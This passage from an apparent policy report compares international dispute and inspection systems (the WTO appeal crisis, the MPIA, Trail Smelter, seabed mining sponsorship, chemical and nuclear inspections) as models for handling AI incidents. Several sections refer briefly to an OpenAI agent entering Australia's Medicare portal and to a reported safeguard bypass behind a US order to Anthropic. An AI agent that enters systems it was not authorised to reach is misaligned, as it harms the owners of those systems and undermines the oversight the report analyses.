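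The United States did not contest that the bonus broke the rules. As Naidu describes, its only defence was an exception for measures that protect public morals, arguing that Americans object to unfair competition. The panel found that officials and senators had argued for the law by talking about energy security, supply chains and manufacturing. The law's design did not fit the moral argument either, because a project using Chinese steel could still claim the basic credit, while using steel from allies such as Japan and Canada also ruled out the bonus. On 30 January 2026 the panel ruled for China.

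On 23 February the United States appealed. The next day it blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for the 95th time (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). Under Article 16, members cannot consider a panel report for adoption until any appeal is complete. This appeal cannot be completed because the Appellate Body is not functioning, so members never vote on the report by reverse consensus. China also cannot lawfully retaliate, because authorisation to do so requires an adopted report.

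Naidu takes the case as proof that powerful members can ignore the rules, and calls the scheme a prohibited subsidy worth hundreds of billions of dollars. That figure covers all the law's energy provisions, but the panel ruled only on the bonus for American content. China had also challenged a tax credit for clean vehicles, but withdrew that claim after Congress ended the credit in 2025, so the panel did not rule on it.

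Other governments have avoided rulings the same way. Naidu counts more than 30 such "appeals into the void" by July 2026, over half of them by developing countries. The Mail & Guardian reported that in September Jorge Castro, who directs the WTO's legal affairs division, put the number at 25, including four in the past year. Naidu's higher count may include appeals already pending when the Appellate Body stopped work. The EU, a leading supporter of restoring appeals, filed one in November 2025. It defended the appeal in EEAS's *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026), saying that the panel had made serious legal errors about subsidies and promising to elaborate once an appeal body became available.

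Many disputes still end without such an appeal. According to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*, WTO Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala said that members had brought 22 disputes in two years, adopted panel reports in five without an appeal, and resolved eight others themselves. China and Türkiye are trying to settle a case about electric vehicles in which the panel has already reported. They have repeatedly asked members to postpone adopting the report, most recently until 17 December 2026, so Türkiye has not had to choose between accepting it and appealing into the void.

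WTO rulings therefore still have some value. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports 55 new cases since the paralysis began, and governments would hardly have brought them if they expected to gain nothing. But the loser now has a veto much like the one it had under GATT, and can threaten to use it in negotiations.

### The patent case and the interim appeal system

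Some members have created a substitute for the empty Appellate Body. In March 2020 ministers from 16 WTO members, including China and the EU, agreed to create the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), according to WTO Plurilaterals' *The MPIA*. Participants promise to take any appeals against each other to arbitration instead. The arrangement is based on Article 25 of the Understanding, which lets governments agree to arbitration and requires them to accept the award. Members do not vote on adopting an award, so even all of them together could not reject one. The normal rules on compliance and retaliation apply afterwards.

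The EU used this route against China over patents that phone makers need to meet standards such as 4G and 5G. From 2020, Chinese courts had ordered some patent owners not to pursue cases about these patents in other countries, under threat of daily fines. The EU complained in February 2022 that the orders stopped its companies from enforcing European patents in European courts. In early 2025 a panel rejected the EU's main claims. The EU appealed on 22 April, and on 21 July the arbitrators reversed much of the panel's reasoning and found that China's policy of issuing such orders broke WTO rules on patents. They gave China 90 days to comply.

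China was therefore bound by an appeal ruling against it, even though it had mostly won the first round, and it could not have escaped the ruling by appealing again. In the tax credit case, China won outright but got nothing enforceable, because the respondent had not accepted an appeal system in advance, as China had in the other case.

Cambodia's entry in September 2026 brought the MPIA to 62 members that account for 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. The member count includes the EU and each of its member states separately. Members also include Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia and Brazil, but not the United States, India or Indonesia. The arbitrators for each case are drawn at random from a pool of ten.

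The MPIA had resolved only two appeals by Okonjo-Iweala's count. She argues that it is valuable mainly because members have promised not to appeal into the void. That is plausible but hard to measure, because nobody knows which members would otherwise have done so. Pelc finds in *Can International Institutions Bypass Spoiler Members?* that governments seem to have joined mainly because they wanted to be able to bring challenges themselves. If so, an AI version would attract countries that expect to complain, while the home states of the largest developers would have little reason to join. China's membership is an encouraging exception, but China has a large stake in bringing trade cases and might see no similar benefit in bringing AI complaints.

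The WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 29 March 2026 did not restore the Appellate Body. Ministers also failed to renew a 1998 ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software downloads, and it lapsed the next day. By May, 60 of the WTO's 166 members had agreed to keep such a ban among themselves, another arrangement that bypasses a blocked consensus. Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries, called the conference a failure. Talks on dispute settlement continue in Geneva, and in October members discussed making panel reports final. Abolishing appeals in this way would prevent appeals into the void but leave panels' legal mistakes uncorrected.

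### Government measures and company conduct

A WTO panel can only judge what a government has done or failed to do, so it could not hear the simplest form of Australia's complaint, that OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal. A company's conduct can count as a government measure if officials order or strongly encourage it, but nothing reported about the incident suggests that US officials did either.

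Australia could instead complain that the United States failed to supervise OpenAI. WTO law allows complaints about omissions, but only where an agreement requires the government to act. The intellectual property agreement, for instance, requires members to give patent owners effective ways to enforce their rights. No WTO agreement requires a government to test AI models or contain AI agents. The lack of such a rule is a bigger obstacle to this complaint than the Appellate Body crisis, and would remain even if the members filled all seven seats.

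The WTO is much better suited to disputes about access to AI markets. If a government let local developers sell a chatbot but banned an equivalent foreign one, the foreign developer's government could complain under the services agreement, provided the first government had committed to open the relevant sector. Antigua's gambling case established that such commitments can cover services delivered over the internet.

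### The national security exception

A government that restricts trade in AI will probably cite national security. Article XXI of GATT allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in listed circumstances, including "war or other emergency in international relations". The services agreement has a similar clause. Governments disagree about whether "which it considers" lets the member invoking the exception decide everything for itself, or whether a panel can check that one of the listed circumstances exists.

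The first panel to rule on the security exception heard Ukraine's complaint about Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia to reach Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that the panel had no power to review its security decisions, and the United States, which was not a party, also argued that the exception was for each government to judge. In April 2019 the panel held that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed. If one did, the government had wide freedom to choose its response, as long as the response was plausibly linked to the emergency. The panel found that relations between Russia and Ukraine had been an emergency since 2014, so Russia won. Neither side appealed, and the members adopted the report.

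In December 2022, in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye, panels applied a similar test to the tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium that the United States had imposed in 2018. The United States cited the threat to its metal industries from excess world production, but the panels found that this was not an emergency in international relations. The United States replied that panels could not second-guess its security decisions, and appealed all four rulings to the Appellate Body, which had no members to hear them. According to Naidu, it is now pressing for the exception to be fully self-judging, which would let any member end a case by invoking it.

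The American position has some merit, since no government wants three trade experts deciding whether it faces a threat. But an exception that nobody can review would cover almost any restriction on advanced AI, because governments can link nearly all of them to hacking or weapons. The 2019 test is a reasonable compromise, though it has not yet held up against a government that lost under it and was determined to resist.

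### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals' access to two of its models, and the company complied by switching them off for everyone for 18 days. This is closer to a WTO case than the Medicare breach is, because a government gave the order. The Brazilian hospital in the earlier example could not file a complaint itself, but Brazil could file one on its behalf.

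Brazil would then have to find a rule that the order broke. GATT restricts export bans on goods, but access to a model running on the company's own computers is almost certainly a service. The services agreement mostly protects foreign companies selling into a market, and has no general rule against refusing to sell services to foreigners. Its rule against favouring some foreign countries over others would not help Brazil much, because the order treated all foreigners alike.

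A Brazilian software company that sold American customers products built on the models might have a better claim. The order would have cut it off while leaving its American competitors with access, which could amount to discrimination if the United States had opened that sector to foreign suppliers. Anthropic's decision to cut off everyone's access would weaken the case, because the American competitors lost access too. Brazil could reply that the order discriminated as written, regardless of how Anthropic complied.

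The United States would presumably invoke national security. Under the 2019 test, it would need to identify an emergency in international relations, and the reported safeguard bypass that prompted the order does not obviously qualify. It might qualify if officials had evidence that a hostile government was using the bypass in a serious crisis, but they could be reluctant to show that evidence to a panel.

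Even a strong claim would have come too late. Urgent consultations can last 20 days before the complainant may request a panel, and the models would have been back online by then. A panel can sometimes rule on a measure that has ended, but it would probably have nothing to recommend, and the hospital would get no compensation for the 18 days. If the panel did rule against the United States, Washington could keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

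A complaint about a permanent restriction would be more realistic. In December 2022 China complained to the WTO about American export controls on advanced computer chips and related services and technology. Developers need these chips to train large AI models. The controls were clearly government measures, were likely to last for years, and applied partly to goods, so China avoided most of the problems Brazil would have. The United States replied that the WTO was not the right place to discuss national security, and China did not ask for a panel in the following two years.

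## The Trail Smelter and deep seabed mining: reaching a company through its home state

Governments have sometimes agreed to answer for harm that private companies cause abroad, although WTO law does not require them to supervise their AI developers. In 1935 Canada accepted binding arbitration over the Trail smelter, whose fumes were damaging American farms. Under the law of the sea, a company that wants to mine the deep seabed needs a state to sponsor it, and the company can appear before an international court in its own name.

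### Fumes across the border

The Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company of Canada, a private firm, smelted lead and zinc at Trail in British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border. It expanded the plant in the 1920s and added two stacks 409 feet high. By 1930 the smelter was releasing nearly 10,000 tons of sulphur a month, more than twice as much as in 1924. Sulphur dioxide drifted down the Columbia River valley into Washington State and damaged crops and trees.

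A farmer named J. H. Stroh made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, accepted that its fumes had done damage, and paid some farmers. The settlements stopped after August 1928, when residents formed an association whose members could not settle without its board's consent. Going to court was difficult because Canadian courts generally refused to hear claims about damage to foreign land, and an American court would have struggled to enforce an order against a plant in Canada.

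The US government raised the matter with Canada in 1927. In 1928 the two governments referred it to the International Joint Commission, a body set up under a 1909 treaty on boundary waters, with three members from each country. The Commission could investigate and make recommendations, but its reports on such matters were not legally binding.

The International Joint Commission's *Injury to property in the State of Washington* (1931), issued in February with the unanimous support of the six commissioners, recommended paying $350,000 for all damage up to 1 January 1932. The money would go into a trust fund, and an administrator would divide it among the victims. The Commission also wanted the company to finish three units that turned sulphur from the fumes into acid, and to keep adding equipment until the fumes did no damage in the United States. The company expected the three units and a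 smaller pilot plant to capture about 35% of the sulphur, at a cost of more than $10 million.

Canada wanted to adopt the report, but the United States refused. It objected to the Commission's definition of damage, under which the company would not have had to prevent occasional harm from unusual weather. In February 1933 the United States complained that the fumes were still causing damage. After further talks, the two governments signed a treaty in April 1935. Canada agreed to pay the $350,000, and both sides agreed to let a tribunal make a final decision on any damage since the start of 1932.

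### The awards of 1938 and 1941

The tribunal had one American member, one Canadian member and a Belgian chairman. Two votes were enough for a decision, and the chairman would decide alone if no two members agreed, so neither government could block the result. UNRIAA's *Trail smelter case* (1952), from the UN's series of arbitral awards, contains the treaty and both decisions.

The United States claimed about $2.1 million, including interest. In April 1938 the tribunal awarded it $78,000, less than 4% of the claim, for damage up to October 1937. Of this, $62,000 was mostly for lost crops and $16,000 was for timber. The tribunal rejected claims for livestock and for lost business in the town of Northport. It also refused to award the cost of the American government's investigation of the damage, which had reached $89,655 by mid-1936, more than the whole award.

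The damage the fumes had caused was harder to prove than their source. Experts on both sides agreed that many trees were in poor condition. The Americans mainly blamed the fumes, while the Canadians blamed insects, drought, fires and bad logging. An American smelter at Northport had also damaged the area before it closed in 1921.

The tribunal used a stricter standard for establishing harm than for valuing it. Once the United States had proved an injury, the tribunal was willing to estimate the loss from crop statistics and fume records. But in 1941 it held that a state that permits cross-border fumes breaks international law only if the case is serious and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of injury. It took this test from US Supreme Court cases between American states. The United States claimed another $34,807 for the years after October 1937 but could not prove any damage.

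Each government had appointed a scientist to assist the tribunal. In early 1938 the tribunal said it did not have enough data to set permanent limits on the smelter, and the governments extended its deadline to late 1940. The tribunal then made the two scientists its own technical consultants and gave them power to direct the plant's operations during a trial period. They sampled the air from aeroplanes and studied it with balloons. Their measurements supported the tribunal's earlier conclusion that the gas travelled high above the ground and sank when the morning sun warmed the surface. Witnesses for both governments had assumed that surface winds carried it.

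The final award, in March 1941, used these findings to set hourly limits that varied with the season, wind and air turbulence. It also required extra cuts in certain conditions.

| Condition | What the smelter had to do |
|---|---|
| Growing season, unfavourable wind, and at least 0.3 parts per million of sulphur dioxide at the nearest recorder for 40 minutes | Cut sulphur by four tons an hour, or stop emitting it if the air was too still, until readings stayed at or below 0.2 for an hour |
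| Rest of the year, unfavourable wind, and at least 0.5 parts per million for an hour | The same |
| Rain or snow | Cut sulphur by two tons an hour until 20 minutes after it stopped |

The smelter had to send both governments monthly figures, and inspectors from either country could enter the plant. After 1942 either government could ask to change the limits. If the other refused, scientists chosen by the two sides would make a final decision. The award also provided for compensation for future damage, even if the smelter had obeyed every limit. But nobody would be paid until the two governments agreed on how to handle claims, so either one could hold up payment.

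The smelter's emissions fell to about 3,250 tons of sulphur a month in 1939, a third of the 1930 level. The tribunal was only partly responsible. Emissions had already fallen to 4,850 tons a month in 1937, before the first award, mainly because the company had installed equipment to recover sulphur.

### Why Canada answered for a private company

Canada had accepted responsibility for the damage in the 1935 treaty. In 1941 the tribunal added that Canada was also responsible under general international law, because "no State has the right to use or permit the use of its territory" to cause serious injury by fumes in another country. Canada did not dispute this principle. The tribunal never considered whether Canadian officials had supervised the smelter carelessly, so it did not decide whether a government that had done its best to prevent the damage would still have to pay.

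Both governments had reasons to consent. The United States had tried diplomacy and a joint investigation, and its farmers had no good alternative. Canada could limit its costs and keep the smelter open, since the tribunal saw its task as finding restrictions under which the plant could continue. Canada was also content for the tribunal to apply American law, under which the Supreme Court had restricted smelters without necessarily closing them. The tribunal pointed out that an American company might harm Canadian interests in the future, so each country had reason to want a fair rule. GATT's repeat users had a similar incentive, but it would be much weaker in a dispute over frontier AI if only one of the two countries had developers.

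The farmers were not parties to the case. The tribunal did not treat the case as espousal either, because the United States had claimed for damage to its territory and used the farmers' losses only to help measure that damage.

Later courts have looked more directly at what a government did to prevent harm. In 2010 the International Court of Justice ruled on Argentina's complaint about pulp mills that Uruguay had authorised on a river between them. The Court treated the duty to prevent pollution as a duty of due diligence and found that Argentina had not proved a breach of it. But it found that Uruguay had broken its duties to notify and negotiate before authorising the mills. A missed notification is usually easier to prove than careless supervision, and this would probably be true for AI incidents too.

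### Sponsors, contracts and the Seabed Disputes Chamber

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, in force since 1994, created the International Seabed Authority to manage minerals on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. A private company that wants to explore or mine there needs a contract with the Authority and sponsorship from a state that is party to the convention. *Observations on the interface between the Authority and sponsoring States* (2019) quotes the main provisions. Article 139 requires states to ensure that companies follow the seabed rules if the companies have their nationality or are effectively controlled by them or their nationals. Article 153 gives the Authority the control over the companies' activities that it needs to secure compliance.

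Disputes go mainly to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, which consists of 11 judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in Hamburg. States accept its compulsory jurisdiction when they join the convention. Article 187 lets states bring cases against each other or against the Authority. It also lets a company and the Authority sue each other over their contract or conduct under it. A sponsored company can also go to the Chamber if the Authority refuses to give it a contract.

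Under Article 188, either party to a dispute about a contract's meaning can choose commercial arbitration instead, unless they have agreed otherwise. The arbitrators must send any question about the convention's seabed rules to the Chamber. Under Article 189, the Chamber's judges cannot substitute their judgment for the Authority's on matters within its discretion. *Navigating The Legal Depths Of Deep-Sea Mining* (Abdul Malik, 2026) notes that they also cannot declare the Authority's rules invalid. But they can decide whether the Authority broke a contract or misused its powers in a particular case, and award damages.

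The Chamber's decisions are binding, and the member states cannot vote to block them. Each member state must enforce them as it would a judgment of its own highest court. Governments therefore lack many of the opportunities to block a ruling that they had under GATT and have regained at the WTO.

The system offers much less to victims outside it. A fishing business harmed by sediment from a mine could not sue the mining company before the Chamber, because the business has no contract with the company or the Authority. Its government could bring a case against the sponsoring state, or the business could try a national court.

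### What a sponsoring state owes

Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 10,000 people, wanted to sponsor a mining company but worried about the cost if something went wrong. In 2010 the Authority's Council asked the Chamber to explain what sponsoring states owe. The Chamber answered unanimously in an advisory opinion, ITLOS's *Responsibilities and obligations of States sponsoring persons and entities* (2011).

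The judges held that a sponsoring state must exercise due diligence, but does not have to guarantee that its company will obey the rules. Due diligence means passing suitable laws, enforcing them, and doing its best to make the company comply. A contract with the company is not enough by itself. The required effort increases with the risk of the activity and can change as scientific knowledge improves. The state also has duties of its own, including taking a precautionary approach and making sure the company assesses environmental effects.

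*Deep Seabed Mining* (Poisel, 2012) explains that the same high standard of diligence applies to rich and poor sponsoring states. The Chamber was concerned that companies would otherwise look for sponsors with weak rules, much as shipowners register ships in countries with few requirements.

A sponsor has to pay for damage only if it failed in its own duties and that failure caused the damage, so some damage can go uncompensated. Suppose a mining company breaks the rules, causes $1 billion of damage and has only $50 million. If its sponsor supervised it properly, nobody has to pay the remaining $950 million. The Chamber declined to make the sponsor cover the shortfall and suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund. If sponsors had to pay regardless of fault, a small state like Nauru could hardly afford to sponsor anyone.

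### The American route around the Authority

The United States never joined the convention. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which licenses seabed mining under a 1980 American law, regards mining in international waters as a freedom open to every state. NOAA's spokeswoman said this freedom requires reasonable regard for other states' interests (Alberts and Alegría, *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*). In April 2025 President Trump ordered NOAA to speed up its reviews, and The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through an American subsidiary.

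In January 2026 NOAA began allowing companies to seek an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit in one application. The subsidiary filed one the next day for about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that this area partly overlaps those where two other Metals Company subsidiaries, Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining (TOML), hold exploration contracts with the Authority. Nauru sponsors NORI and Tonga sponsors TOML.

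Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) says NOAA expects to decide on the application by mid-December. According to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026), the decision is whether to certify the application, which would then go to environmental review, so certification would not yet permit mining. No company has started commercial seabed mining anywhere.

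American courts provide some oversight. The 1980 law lets anyone sue NOAA or a permit holder if the mining may harm their legal interests. On 30 September conservation groups challenged in court NOAA's certification of an exploration application from the same subsidiary. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), a statement by one of the claimants, accuses NOAA of withholding material that the public had a right to review.

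The Authority has no power over the United States, so it looked at the subsidiaries that had signed its contracts. After the company turned to the US government, the Authority asked its technical commission to watch for possible breaches, as Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator* reported. The commission named NORI and TOML. Their contracts require them to comply with the convention, according to Mondaq's *Deepsea Mining Companies Bring Landmark Claims Against The International Seabed Authority*. Helping a sister company mine outside the convention's system could therefore be a breach.

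NORI took the Authority to the Chamber in June 2026, and TOML filed a similar claim. They said that the commission had named them without notice and that the Authority had never disclosed the basis for its decisions. They asked the judges to stop the Authority from refusing to extend their contracts until it had corrected these faults.

On 18 July the Chamber unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process and give both companies the information they needed to respond. The orders also cover how the Authority handles NORI's extension request, according to The Metals Company's *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026) confirms this was the Chamber's first use of its power to hear contested cases. The orders protect the companies' rights while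 the cases continue and do not decide whether the Authority acted unlawfully. As of late November 2026, more than 30 years after the convention took effect, the Chamber had not issued a final judgment in any contested case.

Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports that the Authority's Council met from 13 to 24 July, extended the disputed exploration contract and put off the rules for commercial mining. The Authority has been working on those rules since 2014. So far, The Metals Company has not lost a contract over the Authority's inquiry, and the inquiry has not stopped the American application.

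A complaint might also reach the company through its Canadian parent. Canada belongs to the convention, and Article 139 covers companies that a member's nationals effectively control. Another member could therefore argue before the Chamber that Canada is responsible for the American subsidiary. The argument is untested, but it suggests that a complaints body for AI should consider who controls a developer as well as where it is incorporated.

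Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow as legal obligations, also binds the United States to some of the same environmental duties, including due diligence and assessing environmental effects before mining begins. If so, a state remains responsible for the companies it licenses even if it leaves a treaty system or never joins it. But a duty under customary law does not give any court jurisdiction over the United States. Mathlouthi suggests that the Authority's Council ask the Chamber for another advisory opinion, which would not need American consent.

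### What would work for AI developers

The Trail tribunal's use of technical experts would be worth copying. A tribunal for AI could appoint consultants with access to a developer's systems and let them test safeguards before it set permanent conditions. It might require a developer to cut its agents' internet access whenever monitoring failed, much as the smelter had to stop emitting sulphur when the air was too still to disperse it. But there is no agreed measure of an AI agent's danger comparable to parts per million of sulphur dioxide. The tribunal's trials also took about two and a half years, and a developer might replace its models several times in that period. Conditions on how a developer tests and contains its agents would last longer than limits on a particular model.

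The fumes at Trail came from one plant, and the United States could measure them with its own recorders. But an AI agent may act through servers in several countries, or run on a model that anyone can download, so a victim may not know which company to blame. Most of the evidence may be in the developer's records, as it was after the Medicare portal breach. If those records are complete, investigators could use them to establish what an agent did more precisely than the Trail experts could distinguish fume damage from damage caused by drought and insects. A treaty would have to require developers to keep the records and let investigators see them.

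It would also have to make clear that investigation costs count as damage. In many AI intrusions, finding out what the agent did may cost more than repairing anything it changed. Under the Trail tribunal's reading of its treaty, a government could win and still have to pay for the investigation itself.

The 2011 opinion offers a sensible standard for home states, since it requires more effort as the risk rises. But the Authority's rules set out much of what a sponsoring state has to enforce, and no comparable international rules exist for AI, so a home state could defend almost any level of supervision as reasonable. The gap in compensation might be smaller for AI, because the biggest developers have far more money than most seabed mining firms. It would still matter if the developer were small or the disaster were too costly for any company to cover.

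Sponsorship would be the hardest part to transfer to AI. Seabed miners come to the Authority because they want a secure legal right to minerals that no country owns, and The Metals Company looked elsewhere once Washington offered an alternative. An AI developer can train its models in its home state without permission from any international body. Other states would have to make sponsorship a condition of access to something the developer needs, such as chips or customers.

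The Metals Company may still face pressure of this kind. PJ Media reports that it is considering using existing processing plants overseas, and the convention forbids its members to recognise rights to seabed minerals that a company acquires outside the system. Countries with large markets could similarly refuse to buy from AI developers that have no sponsor. But such a refusal would do little to protect a country from an agent that enters its computers over the internet, because the developer does not need to do business there.

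## Arms control inspections and the Iran nuclear deal: who can stop a complaint

Australia had to rely on OpenAI to learn what OpenAI's agent had done. Some arms control treaties reduce this dependence by letting a government have international inspectors sent to a suspicious site in another country. The accused government has a reason to prevent the visit, so negotiators have argued hard over how many votes it should take to allow or stop one. The treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear tests adopted opposite rules. In 2015 the UN Security Council went further for Iran's nuclear programme, arranging its vote so that a veto would restore sanctions instead of blocking them.

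### Chemical weapons: 31 votes to stop an inspection

The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which has an Executive Council of 41 governments. Only governments can complain, under the procedure in the convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. A government that suspects another of breaking the convention can ask it for an explanation, which is due within 10 days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Council can press for a better one and have experts examine the evidence.

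A government can also go straight to requesting a challenge inspection of any site under the other state's jurisdiction or control, including a private factory. It sends the request to the Council and the OPCW's Director-General, who checks that it is complete and starts preparing the inspection. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives.

The Council has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection. To do so, three quarters of all its members, or 31 governments, must vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. If both sit on the Council, only 39 governments can vote, so the inspection goes ahead if nine of them abstain. The rule is close to the WTO's reverse consensus, except that the Council can stop a plainly bad request without the complainant's agreement.

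The state cannot lawfully refuse the inspection, but it can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, for instance by covering equipment or logging off computers. It also has up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country before it must let them into the site. Traces of a nerve agent would usually survive that long, but an AI developer could delete an AI agent's records in minutes. A similar procedure for AI would therefore need a duty to preserve records from the moment of the request.

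The inspectors report on the facts and on how well the government cooperated. The Council then considers whether the government broke the convention, and whether the accuser abused the procedure and should bear some of the cost. That decision is harder to get than the inspection because it needs two thirds of all Council members, or 28 votes.

In 1984, the United States proposed inspections that no government could refuse. Speed mattered because a government with weapons to hide could move them while others debated. The Soviet Union accepted the idea in 1987, and American officials then began to worry about what inspectors might see at unrelated secret sites. Negotiators responded by limiting what inspectors could see instead of letting governments keep them out. The 12-hour vote was a concession to governments, including China's, that feared powerful countries would use inspections to harass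 or spy on them.

In 1998, Congress passed a law that lets the president refuse an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention if it may threaten national security, although the convention has no such exception. At least one draft AI treaty borrows from the convention, so the treaty's supporters should expect Congress to want the same exception for data centres.

### Nuclear tests: 30 votes to allow an inspection

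The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. Governments adopted it in New York on 10 September 1996 (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, 1996). It cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and several have not, including the United States and China. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

Under Article IV, a government can request an inspection if it suspects a test. The request can be based on data from the treaty's global sensor network, the government's own technical intelligence, or both. The Executive Council then has to approve the request.

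| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Executive Council | 41 | 51 |
| Time to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Votes needed | 31 to stop the inspection | 30 to allow it |
| Effect of an abstention | Helps the accuser | Helps the accused |
| Can the accuser and the accused vote? | No | Yes, if they sit on the Council |

The test-ban treaty takes the opposite approach once an inspection has begun. The inspectors send the Council a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection continues unless a majority of all members votes within 72 hours to end it. The negotiators evidently thought that entering a country needed more political support than staying there.

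The five permanent members of the Security Council, all nuclear powers, made deals on significant parts of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty's verification system, according to Acronym's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997). The United States wanted inspections to go ahead unless the treaty's Executive Council stopped them, because some evidence of an underground test, such as aftershocks and short-lived radioactive gases, soon fades. China wanted the Executive Council to approve each inspection because it feared that the United States would use its better intelligence-gathering to justify visits to sensitive military sites. A draft of June 1996 required approval by a simple majority, and in August the United States agreed to require 30 votes for approval to win China's support.

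The four extra votes mattered because the treaty divides Council seats by region. North America and Western Europe have 10, Eastern Europe has seven, and Latin America and the Caribbean have nine. Together they have 26, exactly a simple majority, but with the threshold at 30 they would need at least four more votes from Africa, Asia or the Pacific.

In talks on an AI treaty, the home state of a large developer would probably favour the test-ban rule, because it would worry about foreign inspectors copying trade secrets. The American position in the 1990s shows that a powerful country can accept inspections that are hard to block if it expects to accuse others more often than it is accused. With AI, the United States would probably expect to be accused more often than it accuses others.

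### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

Neither voting rule has been tested in practice. The nuclear treaty is not in force, and no government has requested a challenge inspection in the 29 years since the chemical weapons treaty took effect.

A government that requests an inspection takes several risks. It must disclose the information behind its suspicion, which may expose an intelligence source. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the weapons have been moved, the accused government can claim that they have cleared it. The accused government may also request an inspection in return. Each year without a request probably makes a first request harder, because it would be an exceptionally serious accusation.

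Governments also have less demanding options, such as the clarification procedure. In October 2021, 45 of them used it to question Russia about the poisoning of opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. Russia replied largely with questions of its own. The accusers learned little, but they put their case on record without having to prove that weapons were at a particular site.

The threat of an inspection may deter violations even if no one requests one. This is hard to check, because a deterred government would have no reason to say so. Syria repeatedly used chemical weapons after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, which suggests that any deterrent effect is limited.

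### Syria: naming the attackers by majority vote

A challenge inspection would have done little to establish who was responsible for the attacks in Syria. The main question was who had dropped a particular bomb, often in territory the government did not control, and investigators had already come under fire there. The OPCW set up a fact-finding mission in 2014, but it could only determine whether someone had used chemical weapons. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint OPCW-UN investigation that could also identify who was responsible. It blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, and Russia vetoed the investigation's renewal in late 2017.

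Britain and its allies then took the matter to the OPCW's full membership, where no government has a veto. Decisions there need two thirds of the votes, not counting abstentions. In June 2018 the members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. Russia objected that only the Security Council could assign blame. The OPCW set up an Investigation and Identification Team, which reported in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017.

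In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons used and the places where it had made and stored them. The decision passed by 29 votes to three, with nine abstentions. Abstentions count against a proposal in the Council, so it had only one vote to spare. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the full membership voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend its rights to vote, stand for the Council and hold office in the organisation. It was the first time the OPCW had punished a member in this way.

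The suspension was mild, and Syria had still not met the conditions for ending it when Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. But the OPCW officially found against a government whose ally had ended the previous investigation. That is a good reason to give the power to investigate AI complaints to a body that decides by majority vote. Such a body can still be slow, as the Ltamenah finding took three years.

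### How a finding on Iran reached the Security Council

Nuclear safeguards work without a complaint from another government. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and let its inspectors check it. The inspectors report through the Director General to the 35-government Board of Governors, which decides whether a country has broken its safeguards agreement. The decision needs only a majority of those voting for or against, and no government has a veto.

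Iran's case began when inspectors found uranium traces at sites it had not declared. The IAEA Board's resolution of 12 June 2025, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, lists three undeclared locations where Iran had kept nuclear material or carried out nuclear work. It says Iran cleaned up sites and gave explanations that were not technically credible. The Board found that these failures since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. MyJoyOnline reported a vote of 19 to three, with 11 abstentions. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and two members did not vote, according to DW.

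The IAEA's statute says that the Board "shall" report non-compliance to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The resolution postponed that report. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month, and Iran suspended cooperation. The Board postponed the report three more times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), before voting for it on 9 September 2026. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports a vote of 23 to three, with Russia, China and Niger opposed and eight abstentions.

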